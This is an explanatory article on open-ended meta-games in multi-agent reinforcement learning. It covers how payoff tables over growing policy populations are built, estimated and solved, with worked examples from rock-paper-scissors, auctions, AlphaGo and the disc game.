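# Open-ended meta-games: empirical game-theoretic analysis over growing populations of reinforcement-learning policies

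## What is a meta-game?

A meta-game is a small game that researchers build from a larger one. In a game such as poker, Go or StarCraft, a player chooses actions throughout play, but in the meta-game the player chooses only once, at the start, which policy to use. A policy is a complete way of playing, and in current work it is usually a trained neural network. A player's population is the set of policies collected for that player so far. Researchers simulate matches between the policies, record the average results in a payoff table, and analyze the table with standard game theory. If training keeps producing new policies, the table keeps gaining rows and columns, and the meta-game is open-ended.

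StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time, is the usual example. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, and reports that it has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A match runs to thousands of actions, so a table with a row for every way of playing would be too large to write down. But training produced almost 900 distinct players in 44 days, and a table of 900 players against 900 has 810,000 entries, or about 405,000 different pairings, which is small enough to solve. Vinyals and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament among all the players and computed, for each point in training, the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit.

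### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory has its own meanings for several everyday words, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce most of them. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a number, the payoff, for each combination of strategies. With two players the rule fits in a table. Here the entries are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

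| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric because both players have the same strategies, and a strategy's payoff against another doesn't depend on which player uses it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock is easy to beat, but one who rolls a die to choose a move is not. Choosing by die roll is a mixed strategy, meaning a probability distribution over strategies. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, so paper is the best response to rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors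 has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Any reply to that mixture earns zero on average.

Most play falls short of equilibrium. Regret measures the shortfall for a single player as the payoff of the best response minus the payoff the player actually gets. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, rock earns 0, scissors earns −1/4 and paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. An opponent who always plays paper therefore wins a quarter of a point per round on average, which is the strategy's exploitability. In a symmetric zero-sum game like this one, where equilibrium play earns zero, exploitability is the most that an opponent can win on average against a strategy.

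Papers define exploitability differently. If both players adopt the rock-heavy mixture, each has a regret of 1/4, for a sum of 1/2. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named this sum NashConv in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and noted that it is called exploitability in two-player games. Several later papers define exploitability as the sum, so an exploitability curve can be twice as high in one paper as in another for the same strategy. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) follow a third convention in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, using the largest regret of any player, here 1/4. All three measures are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

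In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Wellman and colleagues use the example of two people choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go together, the one who prefers that concert gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go separately, both get nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to go to Bach, and another for both to go to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each chooses their preferred concert with probability 3/5, so they miss each other more often than they meet, and each gets only 1.2 on average. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not favour any of the three. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because all their equilibria give the same payoff, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does.

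Rock-paper-scissors is also an example of a cyclic game. Every row of the table adds up to zero, so each move's wins balance its losses and no move is best. In a transitive game, the opposite extreme, a single rating ranks all strategies, and the result of a match depends only on the difference in ratings. Real games combine cyclic and transitive parts.

### Policies and learning

A strategy in rock-paper-scissors is a single move, but in a game that unfolds over time it is a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every situation the player might face. A policy must cover even situations that never arise in a given match, so there are far more policies than actions. With 10²⁶ choices at each of a thousand decisions, there are 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions and even more policies.

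Reinforcement learning is the main way to find a good policy without searching through every possible one. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The program tries to maximize total reward over the whole course of play, because an action that looks good now may do harm later. In a game, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

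Other players complicate this. If they are also learning, the learner's environment keeps changing, and a policy that worked earlier may fail later. Lanctot and colleagues point out that once the opponents' policies are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem, to which any reinforcement learning method can be applied. Solving that problem means finding a best response to those policies. Researchers call whatever computes the best response an oracle, though in practice it is a long and imperfect training run.

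### Open-ended meta-games

A meta-game is a game in which each strategy is a policy for playing an underlying game. The players are the same in both games, and the payoff for a pair of policies is the average result when they play each other. A meta-strategy is a mixed strategy over a population of policies. For example, a player might use the first policy in 30 per cent of matches and the second in 70 per cent.

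Suppose the full game is rock-paper-scissors and each player's population contains only rock and scissors. The meta-game is then a table with two rows and two columns, and its only equilibrium is for both players to always play rock, even though paper beats rock in the full game. Adding paper to both populations changes the equilibrium to an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a restricted game, which strictly speaking limits the strategies but keeps their exact payoffs, from an empirical game or meta-game, whose payoffs are normally estimated from simulation. The paper then uses "restricted game" for both, and many other authors use the terms just as loosely.

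The phrase "open-ended meta-games" is newer than what it describes. Yang and Wang (2020) used it as a section title in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, and Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) stated the idea more formally in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*. They make three claims, and most research in the field addresses at least one of them.

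The payoff table in a meta-game comes from simulation. Researchers estimate the payoff between two neural networks that play StarCraft by running matches and averaging the results, rather than deriving it from the game's rules. This method needs only a simulator, so it works even for auctions and markets that nobody can describe in equations, but the estimates contain error. Wellman and colleagues also point out that the simulator may itself only approximate the game being modeled, and that the table covers only some of the strategies the simulator allows.

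The set of policies also has no fixed end. According to Perez Nieves and colleagues, a game may have infinitely many policies, and training keeps discovering new ones, so the dimensions of the table grow. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) distinguishes deterministic policies, which can be huge in number, from those that choose actions at random, which are infinite in number. A growing population holds only the policies that training has found so far. Rock-paper-scissors has infinitely many mixed strategies, but a population is complete once it holds the three pure ones. A population for a finite game can therefore be completed in principle, but for StarCraft that point is too remote to matter in practice.

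Ordinary solution concepts still apply to a meta-game. A solution concept is a rule for what counts as a solution, and Nash equilibrium is the best known. A meta-game has a payoff table like any other game, so the same algorithms work on it, and they run quickly because the table is small. Both papers illustrate the difference in size with StarCraft. Perez Nieves and colleagues compare hundreds of trained models with 10²⁶ actions at every time-step, while Yang and Wang compare hundreds of tactics with about 10⁸ actions, a figure from an earlier description of the game. These comparisons are loose because they set policies against single actions. Comparing policies with policies would make the meta-game look smaller still. A smaller table is easier to solve, but it is also a less complete sample of the game. The table with only rock and scissors, for example, is very easy to solve but leaves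 out paper.

### From trading strategies to deep learning

Researchers first built small games from simulation to study markets. The earliest published case that Wellman and colleagues could identify is William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, about agents whose bids in an auction decide whether a supply chain forms and who takes part in it. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies and looked for approximate equilibria among them. In 2002, Walsh and a group at IBM did the same for pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three heuristic strategies, which were hand-written rules of thumb. Wellman, who was developing the approach at the University of Michigan, named it in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006). The word "empirical" distinguished it from the deductive game theory of the time. Much of the early material came from the Trading Agent Competition,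 a series of market games in which research teams entered rival programs. One such analysis helped explain the bouts of ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain tournament.

In that work, people chose the strategies first and then built the table. Researchers in robot planning instead started with a game whose strategies they could list in principle but not in practice. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors to watch it. Each complete route plan is a row of a zero-sum game, and each sensor placement is a column. The paper's double oracle algorithm starts with one row and one column and adds best responses until neither side can improve. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds,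 compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole problem at once. It never had to consider most of the strategies, such as paths that take the robot far out of its way.

Co-evolutionary algorithms evolve populations against one another, with no fixed standard of fitness. These populations tend to lose abilities that seem useless for a while but later turn out to matter. To address this, Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed the "Nash memory", an archive that collects useful traits as the search discovers them and stores them as a mixed strategy. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended it to games in which the two sides have different roles. Such an archive is a population with a meta-strategy over it.

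Most of the parts of this approach existed by 2009. That year, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train a response to the equilibrium of a simulated game and added the result as a new strategy. Deep reinforcement learning did not yet exist, so they used an older, tabular method, which limited how complicated a game they could attempt.

Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind combined these parts in 2017 in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). They had found that policies which learn together can overfit to each other. In a simple game of laser tag, on the smallest map, a policy lost 34 per cent of its reward when it played with one trained the same way in a separate run. PSRO instead trains deep networks against mixtures drawn from a growing population, and chooses the mixtures by analysing the payoff table. The researchers wrote that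 its components had been "(re)discovered many times across different research communities", and one aim of their paper was to settle the terminology, which it largely did. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which studies heuristics discovered by language models, still starts from a restricted game, a payoff matrix and a meta-strategy, and defines them much as the 2017 paper did.

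## How is the payoff table built, and how accurate is it?

To build a payoff table, researchers choose a set of policies for each player, play many games with every combination of one policy per player, called a profile, and store each profile's average payoffs. A single game is a noisy measurement of a profile's value because chance events, such as the deal of the cards, and randomness in the policies themselves can change the result. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, prove that the plain average is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low in expectation. The remaining error comes from chance, and halving it takes four times as many games.

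The work of filling the payoff table grows with the population. If each of two players has K policies and training adds one to each side, the table gains 2K + 1 cells, and each cell needs its own batch of games. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) applies PSRO to a game between a network's defender and an attacker. Solving the table takes almost no compute and training a new policy takes one run of limited length, but filling the table takes many complete simulated games for every cell.

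### Counting the entries

With n players and K policies each, there are Kⁿ profiles. Two players with 100 policies each have 10,000 profiles, and six players with 3 policies each have 729. In a symmetric game, many of these are duplicates because a player's payoff depends on how many others use each policy, not on who they are. The table then needs just one row for each way of dividing n players among K policies, for a total of (n + K − 1)! / (n! (K − 1)!) rows. Six players with 3 policies need 28 rows instead of 729 entries. Walsh and the group at IBM introduced this format, the heuristic payoff table, in 2002. Their largest games had twenty agents and three strategies, which require 231 rows instead of about 3.5 billion entries.

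Wellman and colleagues give a complete example. Three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and each bidder always bids the same fraction of what the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. The fraction can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. There are 27 profiles but only ten distinct ones, and these ten supply all the payoffs below, each an average over 10,000 simulations. A row gives the fractions that the other two bidders use, and a column gives the bidder's own fraction:

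| The other two bidders use | Payoff for bidding 0.3 | Payoff for bidding 0.5 | Payoff for bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 0.3, each gets 51.5. A bidder who switches to 0.5 gets 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 gets 28.9, so bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium. If all three bid 0.5, each gets 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 gets 36.9. By these estimates, bidding 0.5 is not an equilibrium, but chance could plausibly produce a difference of 0.1 even after 10,000 simulations.

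The symmetric format shrinks the table less when there are many players and many policies. Ten players with ten policies still need 92,378 rows. Researchers handle such cases by modelling the game with fewer players. In what Wellman and colleagues call deviation-preserving reduction, each player in the smaller game controls one agent and treats every other player as a block of identical agents. If four players model 25 agents, each player treats the other three as blocks of eight. With five policies, this requires simulating 175 profiles instead of 23,751. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but it has worked reasonably well in practice, including in a study of financial markets with up to 216 agents.

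Players with different roles, such as buyer and seller, can't share a population, and each needs a separate payoff table. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) extends the heuristic payoff table to this case by treating each player's table as a symmetric game and looking for equilibria in the two games separately. A pair of equilibria, one from each game, is an equilibrium of the original game if both give positive probability to the same positions in the players' lists of policies.

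They tried this on a small table that PSRO had produced for Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards. The first player had policies A, B and C, and the second had D, E and F. The first player's table has one equilibrium, which is always playing A, because A does better than B and C against every opponent. The second player's table has three: always playing D, always playing F, and a mixture of D and F. Only D matches A in position, since both are listed first, so the original game's equilibrium is A against D.

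### From errors in the entries to errors in the equilibrium

Researchers solve the estimated table, but they want the equilibrium of the true table, the table they would get from infinitely many games per profile. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every entry of the estimated table is within ε of its true value, then a Nash equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true table over the same policies. This means no player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategy alone.

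The proof compares a player's equilibrium strategy with any other policy in that player's population:

1. The opponents may be mixing, so the payoff to either choice is a weighted average of entries. Each entry is wrong by at most ε, so the weighted average is also wrong by at most ε.
2. In the estimated table, the other policy earns no more than the equilibrium strategy, because otherwise the player would switch and it would not be an equilibrium.
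3. The other policy's true payoff is at most ε above its estimate, and the equilibrium strategy's true payoff is at most ε below its estimate.
4. The true gain from switching is therefore at most ε + ε = 2ε.

Both errors can happen together. Suppose a player's current policy truly wins 50 per cent of its games and another would win 60 per cent. If the first estimate is 5 points too high and the second is 5 points too low, both policies appear in the table at 55 per cent, and the player sees no reason to switch.

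The words "over the same policies" are essential because the proof compares the equilibrium only with policies already in the table. It doesn't bound the error from missing policies. The payoffs in the table with only rock and scissors have no error, but its equilibrium is to always play rock, which loses every round to paper. In their abstract, Tuyls and colleagues describe the result as an approximate equilibrium of the "true underlying game", although their proof covers only the strategies in the table. Wellman and colleagues use "underlying game" for the full game, so a reader who combines the two could wrongly conclude that the lemma covers the full game.

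Conversely, as Wellman and colleagues explain, every equilibrium of the true table is at least a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated one. To be sure of finding all the true equilibria, a researcher must therefore collect every 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated table, and some of those will be only 4ε-Nash equilibria of the true table.

### How many games it takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of games needed. If n independent games each have a result between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2ε²n).

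Take a symmetric two-player game that always ends in a win or a loss, and a population of 100 policies. A policy wins half its games against itself by symmetry, which leaves 4,950 pairs to simulate. Suppose the researchers want every win rate to be within 0.05 of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence that all 4,950 are. The chance that at least one misses is no more than the sum of the individual chances, 4,950 × 2e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

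n = ln(2 × 4,950 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 12.2 / 0.005 ≈ 2,440 games per pair,

or about 12 million games in total. By the lemma, an equilibrium of the resulting table is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium over the 100 policies. A player who switches to another of the 100 can raise its win rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Estimating a single pair's win rate within 0.05 at the same confidence would take 738 games, so covering all 4,950 pairs at once only about triples the number per pair. Getting every win rate within 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes 25 times as many games, about 300 million. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) estimates that a game of chess takes roughly 40 minutes when each side may think for up to a minute per move. At that speed, the 12 million games needed for a margin of 0.05 would last about 920 years if played one after another. Researchers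 play them in parallel and with much less thinking time, but that is still too many games for a slow simulator.

Tuyls and colleagues get nearly the same number here, 2,435 games per pair, by multiplying the chances that each entry is accurate instead of adding up the chances of failure. The formula printed in their paper omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm and would give 2,296, which is too few. Their calculation for Leduc poker includes the factor. Winnings in that game run from −13 to 13 chips, and the number of games needed grows with the square of that range. They estimated each entry from 100 games, but getting all the entries within 0.05 chips at 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 886,000 games per entry.

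Running too few simulations can also produce equilibria that don't exist in the true game. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games with 27 profiles each and looked for approximate equilibria in tables estimated from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulations per profile. At 100 simulations, many of the equilibria were spurious, and the number of spurious equilibria fell steadily as the simulations increased.

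### AlphaGo as a meta-game

Tuyls and colleagues also analyzed a meta-game of Go programs. They used match records from the paper that introduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and played no new games. The records cover nine programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. The versions differ in which of three components they use. Rollouts quickly play a position to the end to see who wins, a value network estimates the winner directly, and a policy network suggests moves.

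The researchers took three programs at a time, because the shares of three programs can be plotted on a triangle. They applied replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory that increases a program's share when it scores above the population's average. The AlphaGo version with all three components won 99 per cent of its games against the version without rollouts and 95 per cent against the version without the value network. Wherever the population started, it moved toward the full version, which is also the equilibrium. The researchers found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone.

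Adding Zen, a commercial program that had been among the strongest before AlphaGo, produced a cycle. The version with only a value network beat the version with only a policy network, which beat Zen, which beat the version with only a value network. The equilibrium is a mixture of all three, and the population circles around it without settling. Elo ratings, the single-number system used in chess, can't represent such a cycle. This result depends on which programs are in the table, though. The full version of AlphaGo beats all three, so adding it would make it the equilibrium again.

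Tuyls and colleagues calculated accuracy guarantees for two groups of programs, using records of only 63 to 133 games per pair. For one group, they could be 78 per cent confident that every win rate was within 0.15 of the truth, which makes the equilibrium a 0.3-Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is too weak to show which program is stronger in a close contest, but a few dozen games are enough when one program wins 99 per cent of the time. They calculated no separate guarantee for the cycle with Zen.

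### Getting more from the same games

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds even for the worst-case noise, so the actual error is often much smaller. Wellman and colleagues show this with an auction simple enough to solve exactly, with two bidders and two bidding rules. They simulated each profile 20 times, and a worst-case bound guaranteed only that the entries were within about 5.63 of their true values, which was too loose to be useful.

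They then used the bootstrap, a method that estimates the noise from the data. For each cell they drew 20 results at random from the 20 they had, allowing repeats, and rebuilt the table. They measured the regret of the original equilibrium in the rebuilt table and repeated the process 50 times. The average regret was 0.24, and 95 per cent of the values were no higher than 0.72. The true regret was 0.01. The bootstrap offers no guarantee, but Wiedenbeck and others tested it in 2014 and found that its estimates were often close to the truth.

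Bounds that depend on how much the payoffs actually vary, not just on their possible range, can give the same guarantee with fewer games. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) uses such bounds and reaches the same guarantees with far fewer samples on a wide variety of generated games. The reduction depends on the game. If the winnings in Leduc poker had a standard deviation of 3 chips, such a bound would cut the 886,000 games per entry to about 50,000. For evenly matched policies that can only win or lose, it would not reduce the number, because their results already have the largest variance possible for their range.

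Researchers can also correct for luck. In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, one simulation took seven hours of processor time, and profits depended heavily on how much customers happened to buy. Wellman and colleagues report that using a linear model to adjust each profit for customer demand cut the number of simulations needed by up to half.

Konicki and colleagues record what happens during each game to get more information from it. In one example, the first player chooses one of ten actions, and a random event, A or B, follows with a probability that depends on the choice. The second player sees the event but not the action and chooses one of ten replies. A policy for the second player specifies a reply to A and a reply to B, so there are 100 policies. An ordinary payoff table lists these as 100 unrelated rows, but policies that make the same reply to A lead to the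 same result whenever A occurs. The researchers estimate the probability of the event and the payoff of each ending separately, so each simulation improves the estimates for every policy that shares the same path. Including even a little of this structure greatly reduced the error in the payoffs. The method needs a simulator that reports the events as well as the final result, and someone has to choose which events to include.

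### Playing the games that matter

Uniform sampling plays as many games for a lopsided match-up as for a close one, while adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next game. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) develops an adaptive method for α-Rank, which ranks policies by how much time a random walk spends at each one. The walk tends to move from each policy to ones that beat it. In the version used in the paper, the ranking depends only on which policy does better in each comparison, so the method doesn't need to determine by how much.

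The ResponseGraphUCB algorithm starts with a list of the payoff comparisons that the ranking requires. It plays games, keeps a confidence interval around each average payoff, and removes a comparison once its two intervals no longer overlap. When the list is empty, the ranking is correct with a probability that the user chose in advance. The number of games grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest gap between payoffs, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many games. If two payoffs are exactly equal, the algorithm may never stop.

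Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten policies for simulated soccer, which required 900 comparisons. They allowed 100,000 games, and the versions with full guarantees used all of them without finishing. For some of these versions, demanding higher confidence led to more mistakes, because the algorithm used most of its games on a few comparisons and left the rest undecided. On randomly generated games, versions with looser confidence intervals needed about a tenth as many games and still made few errors.

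Rashid and colleagues point out that many of these comparisons don't affect the ranking. In their example, two good policies always beat two bad ones, and one good policy beats the other 55 per cent of the time. The better of the two good policies gets the whole score, so the only difficulty is identifying it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 740 games at 95 per cent confidence. But ResponseGraphUCB also uses many games trying to decide which of the two bad policies is better, although they are exactly evenly matched.

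Their own method represents uncertainty about the payoffs as a probability distribution. For each entry in the table, it simulates possible results of another game and calculates how much each would reduce the uncertainty about the final ranking. It then plays the game with the largest expected reduction. In the example, it concentrated its games on the two good policies much more than ResponseGraphUCB did, although the final accuracy was only slightly better. With three good and five bad policies, the advantage was clear. Choosing a game took 80,000 α-Rank calculations even in the small example, so the method makes sense only when the games themselves take a lot of computation. The tests used invented payoff tables, not trained policies.

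Researchers looking for an equilibrium can play fewer games in a similar way. In the 100-policy example, they need only a single policy's results against the other 99 to check that it is an equilibrium, and 485 of the 4,950 pairs to check a mixture of five policies. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues use an algorithm that samples every profile a little at first, then adds samples in rounds and drops profiles that are very unlikely to be part of an approximate equilibrium. In the worst case, finding an exact equilibrium still requires every entry.

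### Predicting the missing entries

Researchers can also simulate only some of the entries and fit a regression model to predict the rest. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this by adding a fourth fraction, 0.4, to the three-bidder auction. The simplest prediction is the average of the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5. When the other two bidders use 0.3, this gives (51.5 + 44.2) / 2 = 47.85 for a bidder who uses 0.4. A direct estimate from 10,000 simulations gives 50.48.

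The prediction is wrong by about 2.6, and more simulations of the neighboring entries won't reduce this error, because the payoff isn't linear between 0.3 and 0.5. The lemma still applies if ε includes the prediction error, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't bound that error. To measure it, researchers have to simulate at least some of the entries they hoped to skip.

The example also relies on a single number describing each bidding policy, so that 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Neural networks trained to play StarCraft have no such obvious ordering. Matrix completion avoids this problem by inferring missing entries from patterns among the known ones. For example, if two policies have had similar results against the same opponents, it can predict that they will have similar results against others. A cautious version that Shao and others proposed in 2025 favors equilibria that the simulated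 data support relatively well. Other methods avoid building the full table.

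## Why does the set of policies keep growing?

Researchers keep a population of policies because in many games no single policy beats all the others, or because nobody can tell from the policies found so far whether one does. If one did, they could train it and discard the rest, however many policies the game allows. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ policies that differ in how they play, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*.

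Researchers call this situation "open-ended" in several senses. The word can refer to the endless supply of policies or to the growing payoff table, and Perez Nieves and colleagues combine the two. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the learning process, which is open-ended if it sets its own next objective instead of working toward a fixed one. Self-play, in which a policy trains against its own latest version, is open-ended in this sense because each improvement creates a stronger opponent to beat.

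A process can be open-ended in one sense and not in another. Self-play, for example, produces its own objectives without keeping a payoff table. Adding policies to a payoff table can also stop being useful even though infinitely many remain outside it.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a two-player symmetric zero-sum game by a function φ(v, w), the payoff to policy v when it plays policy w. Each of v and w is the set of numbers that defines a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Swapping the players reverses the sign of the payoff, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). If matches end in a win or a loss, φ can be v's chance of winning minus one half, so a policy that wins 90 per cent of the time has a payoff of 0.4.

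A game is transitive if every policy has a rating f and the payoff is the difference between the ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In such a game it doesn't matter whom a policy trains against, because the opponent's rating is a constant and the same v is best against everyone. But real win rates level off near 100 per cent, so a learner wins almost every game against a much weaker opponent whatever it does, and gets no useful signal. Self-play avoids this by giving the learner an opponent of equal strength.

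A game is cyclic if every policy's payoff averages zero over all opponents:

∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Each policy's rating f is its average payoff against all policies. When policy v plays policy w, the transitive part of the payoff is f(v) − f(w), and the cyclic part is the remainder. The ratings average zero because every win for one policy is an equal loss for another. The transitive part therefore averages f(v) over all opponents, the same as v's total payoff, so the cyclic part averages zero for each policy.

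Suppose policy A beats policy B 90 per cent of the time, B beats policy C 90 per cent of the time, and A beats C 70 per cent of the time. If payoff is the win rate minus one half, and each policy ties with itself, the average payoffs are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Match | Win rate | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
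| B against C | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 30% | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The full game has no such cycle, because A beats both B and C, so a game can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses "transitive" in a weaker sense, which requires only that if one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. A, B and C meet this condition but don't fit the formula. Many disagreements about whether a game is transitive arise because researchers use different definitions.

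The cyclic part still distorts ratings. Suppose A plays both of the others but B and C never meet. Elo ratings settle at values that reproduce the results of the matches played, so C ends up above B because it does better against A. Those ratings imply that C beats B 79 per cent of the time, but it actually loses 90 per cent of the time. If B plays both of the others instead, the ratings put A first, B second and C third. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that this can happen whenever no set of ratings fits all the win rates exactly. The ratings still settle on a single set of values, but those depend on who plays whom.

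### Self-play in the disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a small example called the disc game to show what a cyclic game does to training. Each policy is a point in a disc around the origin, and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Three policies are spaced evenly around the edge of a disc of radius 1: X = (1, 0), Y = (−0.5, 0.87) and Z = (−0.5, −0.87). The payoff to X against Y is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. Y gets the same payoff against Z, and Z gets the same against X, so each policy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. The whole game is also cyclic, because any policy's wins against opponents on one side of it balance its losses to those on the other.

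The best response to a policy on the edge is the point a quarter turn clockwise from it. If self-play starts at (1, 0), the best response is (0, −1), which wins by 1, the largest possible margin. The next policies are (−1, 0), (0, 1), and then (1, 0) again, so self-play returns to its starting policy after four rounds, even though it wins each round by the full margin. Along the way, (−1, 0) only ties with the starting policy, and (0, 1) loses to it by 1.

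Self-play moves away from the center even when the learner takes smaller steps. A learner partway between the center and the edge moves at right angles to the line joining it to the center, so it spirals outward until it reaches the edge. The center is the only policy that no opponent can beat, since it ties with all of them.

A population solves this problem by keeping the old policies. X, Y and Z each lose badly to some other policy, but an equal mixture of the three ties with every policy in the disc, just as the center does.

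### Measuring a population

Rating a single policy makes little sense in a cyclic game, because its wins and losses balance. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measure populations, starting with the results a population can produce. Each policy's row in the payoff table lists its results against the population, and a mixture's results are the weighted average of its policies' rows. The gamescape is the set of all such averages. For rock-paper-scissors, the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the gamescape is the triangle with these corners. Its center, (0, 0, 0), is the result of the equilibrium mixture.

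Adding a second copy of scissors makes the table larger but leaves the triangle's shape unchanged. The gamescape therefore indicates a population's variety better than the table's size does. When Balduzzi and colleagues plotted populations of 40 policies each, the gamescape of a transitive game was a line, and that of a cyclic game was a flat, nearly circular shape.

Relative population performance compares two populations through a game in which one player chooses a policy from the first population and the other chooses from the second. It is the first player's payoff at equilibrium. Suppose the first player has only rock and scissors and the second has all three moves. The first player's best mixture is rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which loses a third of a point per round on average, so the first population's relative performance is −1/3.

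If population Q can reproduce every mixture available to population P, Q's player can always copy whatever P's player would do. Q therefore never loses to P on this measure, and it does at least as well as P against any other population. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that learning should aim to grow the gamescape instead of finding a single best policy. Strictly, the condition in their proof concerns the policy hull, the set of strategies a population can reach by mixing, because a gamescape records only results against the population's own members.

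A population that does "at least as well" may not do any better. In the disc game, a triangle of policies at radius 1 and another at radius 0.5 both contain the center, so each population can guarantee a tie and their relative performance is zero. Against an opponent who always plays (0.5, 0), however, the outer triangle's best policy wins by 0.43 and the inner one's by 0.22. The outer population is no safer, but it wins by twice as much when an opponent makes a mistake.

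Whether the population ever stops growing depends on what it is for. In the disc game, three well-placed policies are enough to guarantee a tie against everyone. Winning by the largest possible margin against every opponent would take all of the infinitely many policies on the edge of the disc. PSRO normally trains against the equilibrium of the payoff table, so it would stop at three policies. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant, rectified Nash response, to keep the population growing.

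### Cycles that nobody has seen yet

Suppose a population contains only X and Y from the disc game. X beats Y, so Y looks useless. If training then finds Z, which beats X, Y becomes the only one of the three that can beat Z. Balduzzi and colleagues state that, in general, any policy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the table shows only in part. Without further assumptions about the game, they say, a finite table supports no strong conclusion about the policies outside it. They note that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover the missing parts, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

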